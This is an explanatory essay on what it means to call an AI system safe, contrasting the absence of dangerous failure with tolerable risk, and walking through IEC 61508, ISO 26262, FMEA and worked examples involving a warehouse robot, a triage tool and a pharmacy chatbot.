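# Safety as the absence of dangerous failure in AI systems, and how it relates to risk

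## What it means to call an AI system safe

In engineering, a safe system is usually one with no failures or conditions that make it dangerous. In risk management, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a system is safe when people can tolerate the risk that remains. A system can be safe by one definition and unsafe by the other. Both ideas are older than artificial intelligence (AI) and come from work on bridges, boilers, trains and chemical plants. Developers and regulators now apply them to self-driving cars, surgical robots and software that helps to decide on loans or medical treatment.

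Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, asked what engineers' concept of safety could mean for machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program derives its rules from data. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) reported that engineers across disciplines use "safety" for "the absence of failures or conditions that render a system dangerous". Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) repeated this wording in a longer paper, *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, and complained that existing notions of safety for machine learning were either tied to one application or of the "I know it when I see it" variety.

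Researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop still had no single concise definition of safety, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Some defined it as never leaving a set of permitted states, so that a small drone, for example, never hits the ceiling. Some defined it as miles driven without an accident or as the avoidance of catastrophic failures, and some tied it to whether a system can explain its behaviour and limits to the people around it.

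### A robot, a camera and a person

An invented example helps to distinguish the terms. A robot carries loads around a marked area of a warehouse. A camera system watches the area and must stop the robot whenever a person enters. People enter each robot's area 200 times a year. The camera misses 1 entry in 1,000, and 1 miss in 10 injures someone. A real operator would have to estimate all of these figures.

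The camera system performs a *safety function*, meaning a function meant to bring equipment into a safe state or keep it there. A *safe state* is a condition in which the hazard is absent or under control, and for this robot it means standing still. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), known as IEC 61508, is the main standard on electronic safety systems. A note in its volume of definitions points out that a safe state sometimes exists only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. An aircraft in flight, for example, has to be controlled continuously to stay safe.

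Designers build the camera system for stated *operating conditions*, meaning its uses and surroundings, such as certain lighting, certain floor markings, and adults on foot. In driving, these are usually called the operational design domain.

A *failure* occurs when a system stops doing what it is required to do, or does it outside its specified limits. The IEC 61508 definition, as reproduced by the OPC Foundation, covers both loss of ability and operation "in any way other than as required". Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, includes only loss of ability, and it distinguishes a failure, which is an event, from a fault, which is the resulting state. The extra clause in IEC 61508 is useful for AI. A camera that misses one worker and detects the next has not obviously lost any ability, and a technician who opened it up would find nothing broken. It has still not operated as required, because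 it must stop the robot for everyone.

Engineers sort failures by origin. *Random failures* come from wear or chance in hardware, such as an image sensor that dies. *Systematic failures* come from a flaw in specification, design, data or training, such as a training set with no images of people crouching. The IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. This is a problem for machine learning, where so many failures come from data and training. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause defeats several protections, as when one power cut disables both the camera and the backup sensor.

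They also sort failures by effect. A *dangerous failure* puts people, property or the environment in a hazardous situation, or disables the function meant to protect them, as when the warehouse robot misses a person. Iddir (2024), in *Typology of failure rates*, summarises the IEC definition in similar terms. A *safe failure* leaves the system in a harmless condition, as when the robot halts for a shadow. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* quotes the IEC's phrase for this, "spurious operation of the safety function". *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter of a safety-engineering book, instead calls a failure dangerous if it makes the system substantially riskier to keep running. Under that definition, identifying a dangerous failure requires some notion of risk, so the two ideas of safety are not fully independent.

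A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as the moving robot with its load, which endangers nobody until a person comes within reach. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by language models, follows the machinery standard ISO 12100 in describing a sequence from a hazard, to a *hazardous situation* in which a person is exposed to it, to harm. System-safety engineers often define a hazard differently. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) quotes a definition of a hazard as a system state that will end in an accident if the surroundings are at their worst. By that definition, the hazard is the robot moving while its camera is blind, which a designer can try to rule out. *Definitions and Terminology* points out that a closely related definition, as it stands, would make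 even a routine airline flight a hazard, since the aircraft could fly into a storm.

*Harm* is injury or damage to people, property or the environment. That is close to the wording in *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC wrote for people who draft other standards. Habli (2025) observes in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that some writers on AI also count discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions as harm. He leaves open whether these belong to AI safety or to the wider field of responsible AI, but wants safety assessors to consider them either way.

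*Risk* is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC breaks the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the robot example, the 200 entries are the exposure, the 1 miss in 1,000 is how often the hazardous event occurs, and the 1 injury in 10 misses reflects how often people fail to get out of the way. These figures don't measure severity, since "injures" covers both a bruised shin and a crushed leg.

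An older and more precise definition treats risk as the expected value of harm. *Definitions and Terminology* traces this definition to a 1711 Royal Society paper by De Moivre. Its commentary on the definition adds that deaths, financial losses and ruined land don't have to be combined into one number, because risk can be a list with an entry for each kind of harm. It also cautions that an average can mislead badly when the events that matter are rare and extreme.

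*Residual risk* is the risk left after protective measures. *Tolerable risk*, which many sources call "acceptable" risk, is the level accepted in a given context. That level varies greatly. Varshney and Alemzadeh contrast road traffic, with hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, and commercial aviation, with tens.

### Why "absence" became "minimisation"

Nobody knows how to build a camera system that never misses. IEC's rules therefore set a minimum failure rate that designers may target for a safety function carried out by a single electronic system. For a function that acts only occasionally, the minimum is an average probability of dangerous failure of 1 in 100,000 each time the function is needed. For one in frequent or continuous use, it is one dangerous failure per billion hours. IEC explains that these limits represent what relatively complex systems could achieve at the time, though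 simpler designs might do better. For the same reason, none of IEC's four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, requires a failure rate of zero. IEC circulated a draft third edition of the standard's definitions in 2025, so the wording may change.

If "absence" were read strictly, every complex system would be unsafe, and the word "safe" would not help anyone choose between a good system and a bad one. According to ISO/IEC, the public often mistakenly takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, whereas some risk is inherent in any product. It advises drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers may think the word guarantees that nothing can go wrong. Habli makes the same point about AI, writing that complex technologies are rarely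 absolutely safe, which is why classic definitions, going back to William Lowrance's 1976 work, refer to *unacceptable* risk.

Varshney's stated aim was a precise definition that would fit any field, but he moves from "absence" to "minimization" within a few sentences and does not argue for the change. The standards contain a good argument for it, though it shows only that dangerous failure cannot be eliminated entirely. The definitions differ on how much failure is acceptable and on whether a failure rate is the right thing to minimise.

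### Three definitions side by side

ISO/IEC defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Habli adapts this to AI as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He includes the words "use of" because he treats safety as a property of a whole system in its setting, so a model can only be judged safe or unsafe in the place where people use it, such as a hospital or a road.

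The other alternative to defining safety as an absence comes from philosophers of engineering. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety-engineering literature and argued that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes important aspects of these principles easier to understand. In this narrower sense of risk, the probabilities are known, whereas under uncertainty they are unknown or only partly known. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing knowledge that somebody could in principle obtain. Varshney adopted the resulting definition of safety as the reduction or minimisation of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events.

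| Safety as | What an assessor counts | What stays out of the count | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of dangerous failure | Every way in which the system can fail into danger, whether or not anyone is near | How often people are exposed and how badly they are hurt | Any miss at all disqualifies the camera |
| Freedom from intolerable risk | Probability and severity of harm, set against an accepted level | Hazards that nobody has recognised | Entries, misses and injuries together, plus severity |
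| Reduction of risk and epistemic uncertainty | Probability and severity, and also how little anyone knows about them | A level at which to stop | Whether "1 in 1,000" still holds at night or after a change of uniform |

Suppose the warehouse closes for a month and the robot keeps running. There is no risk to people because nobody is there to be hurt, but the camera is as likely as before to miss a person. An engineer who looks for dangerous failures still has something to repair, while one who looks only at risk has no reason to act until the warehouse reopens.

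A system can cause harm without failing, which is a reason to define safety in terms of risk rather than the absence of dangerous failure. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026; "anquan" is Chinese for both safety and security) cites ISO 21448, a standard covering unreasonable risk from a system's limitations or foreseeable misuse "even without system failure". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further and includes harm that comes from the intent behind a system, which the system may carry out flawlessly. The engineering definition that Varshney reports leaves some room for such cases with the words "or conditions". In practice, though, failures are easier to list than conditions, and an assessor who considers only failures will miss these cases.

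The argument for adding uncertainty to the definition of safety is that risk calculations cannot include hazards nobody has recognised. ISO/IEC explains "safe" as being "protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". Hansson (2006) argues in *Safe Design* that engineers have always guarded against unrecognised hazards as well. For example, building a bridge to carry twice its expected load protects against heavier traffic and weaker steel, for which statistics may exist. It also protects against unknown ways of failing and mistakes in the design calculations, for which there are no statistics. *Safety and decision-making*, a thesis on the concept of safety, concludes that such practices cannot be fully explained if safety means only the reduction of risk.

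Hansson's best-known illustration starts with the Titanic, which had sixteen watertight compartments and could float with four of them flooded, so its owners provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson then supposes that a shipbuilder has a convincing plan for a truly unsinkable ship. The estimated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would still fit the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

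One serious objection is that all uncertainty can be expressed as probability, a position Varshney acknowledges some decision theorists hold. An analyst could put a 1 per cent chance on the sinking calculation being mistaken, and the ordinary risk calculation might then justify the lifeboats. Hansson answers that a calculation can hardly be adjusted accurately for the possibility that it is wrong. This seems right as a description of practice, where the 1 per cent would be a guess, but it does not show that guessing is worse than treating the doubt separately. The other serious objection is that uncertainty about harm can never be eliminated. An instruction to minimise it sets no stopping point, so a warehouse manager cannot use it to decide whether to switch the robot on, as they could with a tolerable level.

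Habli defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and accounts for uncertainty through the degree of confidence with which anyone may claim it. Such a claim usually takes the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Habli's formulation is probably the most workable one for someone who has to make a decision, provided that the confidence is actually argued for. This is hardest to do for a *general-purpose model*, one built for many tasks rather than one specified function, because its use may be unstated.

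### Varshney's formal version

Machine learning already has a quantity called risk, and Varshney takes it as his starting point:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

X is the input, which in the warehouse is a camera image, and Y is its correct label, "person" or "no person". The function h predicts a label from an image, and training selects h from a set of candidate functions, H. The loss function L compares the prediction h(X) with the correct label Y and returns a number for how bad the error is. E is the expected value, which is the average of that number over all possible pairs of image and label, weighted by probability. This average is R(h), the risk of using h.

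The loss in this formula need not measure injury. One common choice is the squared difference between prediction and truth. If 1 stands for a person and 0 for an empty floor, a missed person gives a loss of (0 − 1)² = 1 and a needless stop gives a loss of (1 − 0)² = 1, so the dangerous failure and the safe failure count equally. Varshney proposes defining loss by how bad an outcome is for people, which may depend on the input X as well as on the labels. For example, missing a worker in the robot's path is worse than missing one at the far edge of the area. The loss may also depend on who is judging the outcome. In Varshney's example of loan approval, the applicant always wants a yes, the lender wants a yes only for people likely to repay, and society wants fair treatment across groups. Only the lender's interest matches the usual loss function.

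Varshney also counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, and treats anything below that as a matter of quality. A needless stop that delays a pallet falls below it. He gives no figure for the threshold, although it determines which outcomes count as safety problems. Varshney and Alemzadeh use it to exclude a biased job advertisement from safety, arguing that any loss to the person who sees it is delayed and hypothetical. Someone with the broader view of harm that Habli describes would object, and applying the threshold to one outcome at a time does have a weakness here, because it ignores a small loss however many people suffer it.

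Even with a well-chosen loss, training does not minimise R(h) directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities of images and labels. Developers have m training examples, the pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), and minimise the average loss on those, the *empirical risk*:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

As m grows, this average approaches the true risk, provided that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution the system will meet in use. Epistemic uncertainty arises when that condition fails or when examples are scarce. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe both problems in a project to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months. A few predictive features reflected contracts that required the staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period, a pattern that would not hold in future. One employee in Australia had gone 17 years without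 promotion and resembled nobody else in the records, so a prediction about that person could rest only on assumptions built into the method.

The formula shows why lowering the average further does not help. If no training image contains a crouching person, crouching people add no terms to the sum. Two candidate functions might agree on every training image even though only one of them detects crouching workers. They would then have the same empirical risk, so minimising it gives no reason to prefer either. Developers often add a penalty for complicated functions, which may break the tie, but it favours the simpler function whether or not that function detects people who crouch.

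Averages are also a poor guide when a system makes few predictions that matter. Varshney notes that over a small number of cases, a system's actual loss can be much larger than its true risk, even if h is the best function available. He therefore separates two kinds of application. In the first, which includes medical diagnosis, loans and prison sentencing, errors are serious and data often unrepresentative. In the second, which includes choosing the top story on a news site, developers can test on millions of clicks and an error does little harm. He considers risk minimisation sufficient for the second kind, but for the first he turns to four strategies from safety engineering: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. The warehouse camera belongs to the first kind, since its errors can injure people and each robot encounters only 200 entries a year.

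## Deciding which failures are dangerous

The warehouse camera can go wrong in many ways, but only some endanger anyone. To find those, an analyst starts from what the system has to do. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that a failure always relates to a required function. In their example, a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds has failed if it takes 16, even though it did close. If its designers aimed for 10 seconds and it takes 14, that is only an *error*, a deviation from the target that still meets the requirement.

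### From a function to a sorted list

The analyst first writes down the function and the operating conditions. In the warehouse, the function might be to stop the robot within half a second of an adult on foot entering the marked area, and the condition might be normal lighting. The time limit is needed because a late stop would otherwise count as a success. Stating the lighting condition prevents a dispute, after an accident in a power cut, over whether the camera failed or the operator misused it.

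The next step is to list the ways the output can be wrong, whatever the cause. For a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute, Lundteigen and Rausand list no output, too little, too much and too much fluctuation. Writing that list requires only the requirement, not knowledge of the pump's internals. The same approach gives five entries for the camera: no stop signal, a late signal, a signal that ends while the person is still in the area, a signal when nobody is there, and a signal that flickers on and off. "Dirty lens" does not belong on the list because it is a cause, though many sources of failure data mix causes with wrong outputs.

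The analyst then works out how each entry would affect the robot and the people around it. If the stop signal comes half a second late, a robot moving at 2 metres a second travels another metre, far enough to reach someone 80 centimetres away. To judge these effects, the analyst needs a specified safe state. The robot can stand still, but a car in the fast lane cannot safely do the same, and IEC notes that equipment may pass through intermediate safe states before reaching the final one.

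The last step is to sort the failures into those that are dangerous, those that are safe and those that change nothing. Engineers also record whether anyone would notice each failure. ISO/TR 12489, an ISO technical report on the reliability of safety systems that IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* reproduces in part, classes a failure as detected if it is immediately evident to the staff who run and maintain the equipment. If the camera goes dark and an alarm sounds while the robot keeps moving, the failure is dangerous but detected. If the camera misses a person, no alarm sounds, because the camera sends the same signal as it would for an empty floor. Most of a trained detector's dangerous failures are probably undetected in this way.

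### Why a part on a shelf has no dangerous failures

According to ISO/TR 12489, "Components have only failure modes". A *failure mode* is a way of failing, such as a valve not closing. It becomes dangerous or safe only once the component is part of a safety system. The IADC Lexicon reproduces the remark that the idea of a dangerous failure is "irrelevant for an individual item on the shelves".

When the person detector in the warehouse misses someone, the robot keeps moving towards them. If the same detector were used to sort holiday photographs, a miss would only leave someone out of an album. A company that sells the detector can publish how often it misses people, but only the buyer, who knows what the detector will control, can work out how many of those misses are dangerous.

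Whether a valve failure is dangerous depends on what the valve has to do. For a valve that has to shut off a flow, Lundteigen and Rausand classify failing to close and leaking when closed as dangerous, and closing too early and failing to open as safe. If an engineer fits the same valve to an emergency cooling line, where it has to open, failing to open becomes dangerous.

How a failure is classified also depends on the state of the rest of the system. If three cameras watch the area and the robot stops when any two report a person, one false report only brings the robot closer to a stop, but a second stops it. ISO/TR 12489 treats these two false reports differently, even though the sensor failure is the same.

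An analyst who draws the system boundary too tightly can miss which failures are dangerous. ISO 26262, the main standard on electronic safety in road vehicles, defines a system as including at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator, the part that moves something. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) adopts a looser definition that lets an engineer treat each of the three as its own system. This is convenient for design, but identifying dangerous failures requires the wider boundary, because a wrong label can hurt someone only when it affects how something moves.

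### When a needless stop is dangerous

A needless stop is safe in the warehouse because standing still harms nobody there. On a motorway, a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. Derek Fowler, a safety consultant, has a useful way of describing the difference. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, separates the *loss* of a safety function from its *corrupt* operation, meaning that it acts at the wrong time or in the wrong way. Loss leaves people exposed to a risk that was there already, while corrupt operation creates a new one. He writes the risk reduction that people actually get as

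δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(c) − δR(l)

where δR(max) is the reduction from a function that never fails, δR(c) is the risk added by corrupt operation and δR(l) is the reduction given up through loss.

Suppose a fleet of cars without automatic braking would injure 100 people a year, and flawless automatic braking would prevent 80 of those injuries. A real system sometimes fails to brake when it should, so 8 of those 80 injuries still happen, and it sometimes brakes needlessly, which injures 15 other people. The real reduction is 80 − 8 − 15 = 57. Halving the needless braking would prevent 7.5 injuries a year, almost as many as eliminating every miss. An engineer who had classified needless braking as "safe" would have overlooked this improvement.

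The figures also illustrate Fowler's wider conclusion that an analysis of failures cannot by itself establish whether the risk is tolerable. Even if the braking never failed, 20 people would still be injured, and an analysis of failures would not count them.

### How IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 sort the same failure

In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a failure is dangerous if it "prevents a safety function from operating when required". A failure of a function in continuous use is dangerous if it puts the equipment into a hazardous state. A safe failure triggers the safety function when it isn't needed, which puts the equipment into a safe state or keeps it there. Both definitions, which Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce, also cover failures that only make these outcomes more likely.

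Iddir gives a broader definition, in which a failure is safe if it has no potential to create a dangerous state or disable the safety function. A burnt-out status lamp would qualify. According to the handbook summary in O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, the 2010 edition counts a failure as safe only if it forces a safe state, so the lamp now falls into a separate group. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous*, an engineer's blog post, describes two such groups: "no effect" failures, in parts that help carry out the safety function but whose failure does not directly affect it, and "no part" failures, in components that play no part in it.

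The change closed a loophole. Designers use a figure called the safe failure fraction to help decide how much redundancy a system needs:

safe failure fraction = (safe + dangerous detected) ÷ (safe + dangerous)

If a circuit has 100 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours and 100 failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected, its safe failure fraction is 100 ÷ 200, or 50 per cent. Adding parts with 300 harmless failures per billion hours, and counting those failures as safe, raises the fraction to 400 ÷ 500, or 80 per cent, although the circuit is as dangerous as before.

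ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 and, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who use it sort *faults*, the conditions that can lead to failures, by whether they threaten a *safety goal*, a top-level requirement such as "the car must not brake without cause". Microchip's glossary *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines a safe fault as one that does not significantly raise the probability of violating such a goal. The burnt-out lamp mentioned earlier is an example. A latent fault causes no unsafe operation by itself but may stop the car from detecting an unsafe condition. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that random hardware faults count towards either a single-point or a latent-fault measure, depending on whether there is redundancy.

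If the warehouse camera were fitted to a car to trigger emergency braking, the two standards would probably give these results:

| What happens | IEC 61508 (2010) | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| A status lamp burns out | No effect | Safe fault |
| The image sensor dies, with no backup and no alarm | Dangerous, undetected | Single-point fault |
| The camera's self-test stops working | Disputed: no effect or dangerous | Latent fault |
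| The car brakes hard for a shadow | Safe, if standing still is the safe state | Violates the goal of no braking without cause |

How to classify the loss of the self-test is disputed because the camera still detects people without it. The Analog Devices engineer would call the loss "no effect", but concedes that the second clause of the definition could make it dangerous, since later camera faults would go unnoticed. The safety consultancy exida also finds the 2010 categories unclear. In exida's *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance*, a failure is dangerous if the system does not respond to a demand, and safe if the system goes to its fail-safe state without a demand. These definitions are simpler to apply, but they would still class needless braking on a motorway as safe.

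Carmakers often accept a design in which a single fault disables a safety mechanism. Power Systems Design, a trade magazine, explains that they treat such faults as latent and expect diagnostics or the driver to detect them. A driverless car has no driver to notice these faults.

The standards also differ on what counts as harm. IEC's definition includes damage to property and the environment, whereas ISO 26262's includes only physical injury or damage to people's health, as *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* points out. A fault that could only leak oil into a stream could therefore be dangerous by IEC's definition but not by ISO's.

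In cars, the cause of a failure also affects which safety standard covers it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns broken hardware, bad calibration and software crashes mainly to ISO 26262, and assigns fog or dirt on a radar cover to ISO 21448, the standard for harm without malfunction. A cracked lens that lets moisture in belongs partly to both. A pedestrian the car fails to detect is in the same danger whatever the cause, so an analyst who works from only one standard may leave out missed detections covered by the other.

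### Accuracy can point the wrong way

Suppose that two detectors each examine 1,000 warehouse scenes, of which 100 contain a person.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 10 | 30 |
| People missed, out of 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Needless stops, out of 900 empty scenes | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97% |
| Share of people missed | 10% | 1% |

A buyer who compared accuracy would choose A, but B is safer because A misses ten times as many people. Accuracy, like squared loss, gives every error the same weight, so B's 29 harmless stops outweigh the nine extra people A misses.

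B is the better choice if a miss is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a needless stop. If one miss is as bad as *w* needless stops, A's errors are equivalent to 10*w* needless stops and B's to *w* + 29, so B's are less bad when 9*w* is more than 29. In a warehouse, where a needless stop delays a pallet but a miss may crush a leg, a miss is easily more than 3.2 times as bad.

The threshold depends on how often people appear. If only one scene in 1,000 contained a person, and both detectors kept their error rates, A would miss 0.1 people per 1,000 scenes and B would miss 0.01, but B would stop needlessly about 32 times. A miss would then have to be about 358 times as bad as a needless stop for B to be safer. That may well be true in a warehouse, but on a motorway, where each needless stop has some chance of injuring people, A could be the safer detector.

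Needless stops can also become dangerous indirectly. Workers tired of restarting the robot may switch off the camera, which then can't detect anyone. Lundteigen and Rausand include a detector in bypass mode among the operational failures they take from a Norwegian handbook on safety systems.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers usually carry out this sorting in a table, by a method called *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA). It has six steps:

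1. Divide the system into parts or functions, and state what each has to do.
2. List the ways in which each can fail.
3. Follow each failure to its effect on the neighbouring parts, and then on the whole system and the people near it.
4. Note the possible causes, and whatever already prevents the failure or reveals it.
5. Rate each row, and rank the rows.
6. Change the design to deal with the worst rows, then analyse the changed design.

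A few rows for the warehouse might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | No image | Dead sensor | Alarm sounds, robot keeps moving | Dangerous, detected |
| Camera | Repeats an old image | Software crash | Robot keeps moving past anyone who enters | Dangerous, undetected |
| Detector | Reports nobody when a person is there | No crouching people in the training images | Robot keeps moving | Dangerous, undetected |
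| Detector | Reports a person on an empty floor | Shadow | Robot stops | Safe |

In a variant that exida developed, analysts add a failure rate to each row and total the rates for each category. A more common way to rank rows is to score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. This can rank a nuisance above a fatal failure. For example, a fatal failure with scores of 10, 1 and 3 gets 30, while a nuisance with scores of 3, 4 and 3 gets 36. Analysts can avoid this by separating the dangerous failures from the rest before multiplying the scores.

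FMEA normally examines one failure at a time. Combinations quickly become unmanageable, since 50 failure modes make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) therefore stops at pairs, and notes that ISO 26262 treats failures needing more than two faults as safe unless the car's safety concept requires otherwise. This is reasonable when faults are independent, but much less so if three cameras run the same trained detector, because one gap in the training data can make all three miss the same crouching worker.

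Researchers disagree about whether FMEA suits machine learning. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) accepts that machine learning has some faults of its own, such as a flaw in the training set or the learning algorithm, but argues that a neural network fails like any other software, by giving a wrong output for some input, so the existing recommendations apply. Heidy Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA is unsuitable because engineers developed it for hardware parts that fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software failures are systematic. A method that looks for defective parts will also miss problems that arise only when the whole system operates.

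They are partly talking about different uses of the method. Listing wrong outputs and tracing their effects doesn't require failure rates, and works as well for a neural network as for a pump. Khlaaf's objection is strong against anyone who assigns failure frequencies to a trained model as they would to a relay, or who treats the finished table as the whole safety assessment. She would keep FMEA as part of a broader analysis of the system, which is compatible with the 2017 paper's argument.

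The method goes wrong most easily when analysts fill in the table from memory. The warehouse team might remember trouble with crouching workers, dim light and reflective jackets, write three rows, collect more training images for each, and close all three. The table would then show no open dangerous failures, but it would have no row for someone lying injured on the floor or half hidden behind a sheet of glass. Because the table looks complete, it may persuade a manager that nobody needs to look for missing rows. IEC recognised a related difficulty when it left the concept of "fail safe" out of its 1998 edition, explaining that the concept may be of value when failure modes are well defined and complexity is relatively low. A trained detector rarely meets either condition.

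Starting from the required function helps because a row such as "no stop signal while a person is in the area" covers every miss, including those nobody has imagined. Testers can measure how often this happens without knowing why. The list of causes will still be incomplete, and such a broad row doesn't show engineers what to repair. They need the specific rows too, as long as nobody mistakes those for a complete list.

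### A triage tool and a question about a dose

A hospital emergency department might use a tool that ranks patients by urgency. The tool's function is to put each adult into the correct category out of five within a minute, using measurements that a nurse enters. The rank can be too low, too high, late, missing or attached to the wrong patient. A rank that is too low is dangerous because someone with a heart attack may wait for hours. A missing rank is safe if a nurse then assesses the patient. The safe state is therefore assessment by a person, which is available only while enough nurses are on duty.

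A rank that is too high is harder to classify as safe or dangerous. The patient is seen early and comes to no harm. On a quiet night nobody else is harmed either, but when the waiting room is full, everyone behind that patient waits longer, and one of them may be seriously ill. An analyst who considers only that patient will call the failure safe, while one who considers everyone waiting may call it dangerous. The procedure cannot be used to settle whose harm counts, so somebody has to decide that and write it down before the sorting starts, preferably after asking the people who would have to wait.

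Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much liquid paracetamol to give a feverish child. The chatbot may give a dose that is too high or too low, confuse milligrams with millilitres, assume the patient is an adult, or leave out a warning about another medicine that contains the same drug. It may also refuse to answer. Too high a dose can damage the liver, while one that is too low mostly prolongs the fever, though a parent who sees no improvement may give more.

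ISO/TR 12489, as recorded in the IADC Lexicon, calls a failure safe "only with regard to a given safety function". Many developers would call the refusal a safe failure, which is right with regard to a filter that exists to block dangerous answers. Blocking a harmless answer is a needless operation of that filter, like the robot's halt for a shadow. But the chatbot still failed to give the parent the dose they needed.

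Whether the refusal endangers the child depends on what the parent does next. If a pharmacist is available, the parent can ask them, but at three in the morning the parent may guess or use a figure from an internet forum. Refusal is worse if the child has already swallowed half the bottle, because serious liver damage can develop before the child looks ill, and the parent may wait until morning. A refusal that tells the parent to call a poison centre immediately would be much closer to a safe state.

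One argument for refusing anyway is that the developer cannot see who is asking, and someone planning an overdose might type a similar question. A strict filter protects that person but leaves parents without an answer, while a looser one answers the parents but gives that person less protection. Estimates of how many people are in each group would help, but the developer would still have to judge how much harm to one group is acceptable to prevent harm to the other. I would not let anyone list "refuses to answer" as safe until they had also written down where the person can get an answer instead.

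## Finding harm that no failure explains

An analyst who sorts failures starts from what a system is required to do, and so can miss harm that occurs even when the system meets its requirements. Suppose the warehouse robot is carrying a stack of crates 2 metres tall and 40 centimetres deep when a worker steps into its area. The camera detects the worker at once, and the robot brakes from 2 metres a second to a standstill in half a second. The stack topples forward onto the worker. The camera, software and brakes all worked as specified, so a table of their failures would not include this accident.

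The stack tipped because the robot stopped in half a second, as specified. A stack starts to tip when the robot's deceleration exceeds gravity multiplied by the stack's depth and divided by its height. For this stack, 0.4 metres deep and 2 metres high, that limit is 9.8 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 1.96 metres per second squared. Stopping from 2 metres per second in half a second requires a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, about twice the limit.

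### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that engineers confuse safety with reliability, which is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

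Leveson's main example of something reliable but unsafe is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for that design. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their program shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Leveson calls this a *component interaction accident*, and thinks such accidents are becoming more common because engineers can no longer think through, or test, every interaction in a modern system.

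Her example of something unreliable but safe is a human operator who ignores a written procedure. Such an operator is unreliable by definition, yet operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that was wrong for the circumstances. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, operators followed their training and an accident resulted.

The lander as a whole arguably did fail, since it had to land in one piece, but a system can be reliable as a whole and still be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that produces chemicals very reliably while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. Making chemicals is the plant's *requirement*, and keeping toxic material out of the surroundings is a *constraint* on how it makes them. A plant can satisfy one while violating the other.

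Making a part more reliable can even increase the harm. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure. Suppose a thin-walled tank bursts once in 100 years and injures one person, while a thicker one bursts once in 200 years and injures five. The thicker tank fails half as often but causes 0.025 injuries a year instead of 0.01. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, uses this example from Leveson to argue that a valve to release the gas may be a better investment than thicker walls. The chapter applies the same reasoning to accuracy, since a better model makes fewer mistakes but each one can do as much damage as before. Yet it opens by defining safety as the prevention of harmful "system failure or malfunction", which would exclude accidents in which every component works as specified.

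### Is a bad specification a failure?

Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which was written in 2023 and reappeared in 2026, draws a similar distinction for AI. Many AI researchers use "safety" to mean *value alignment*, designing a system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement, because it states what the people behind a system want from it. Safety engineers also have to work out what harm could follow if the system did exactly what those people wanted.

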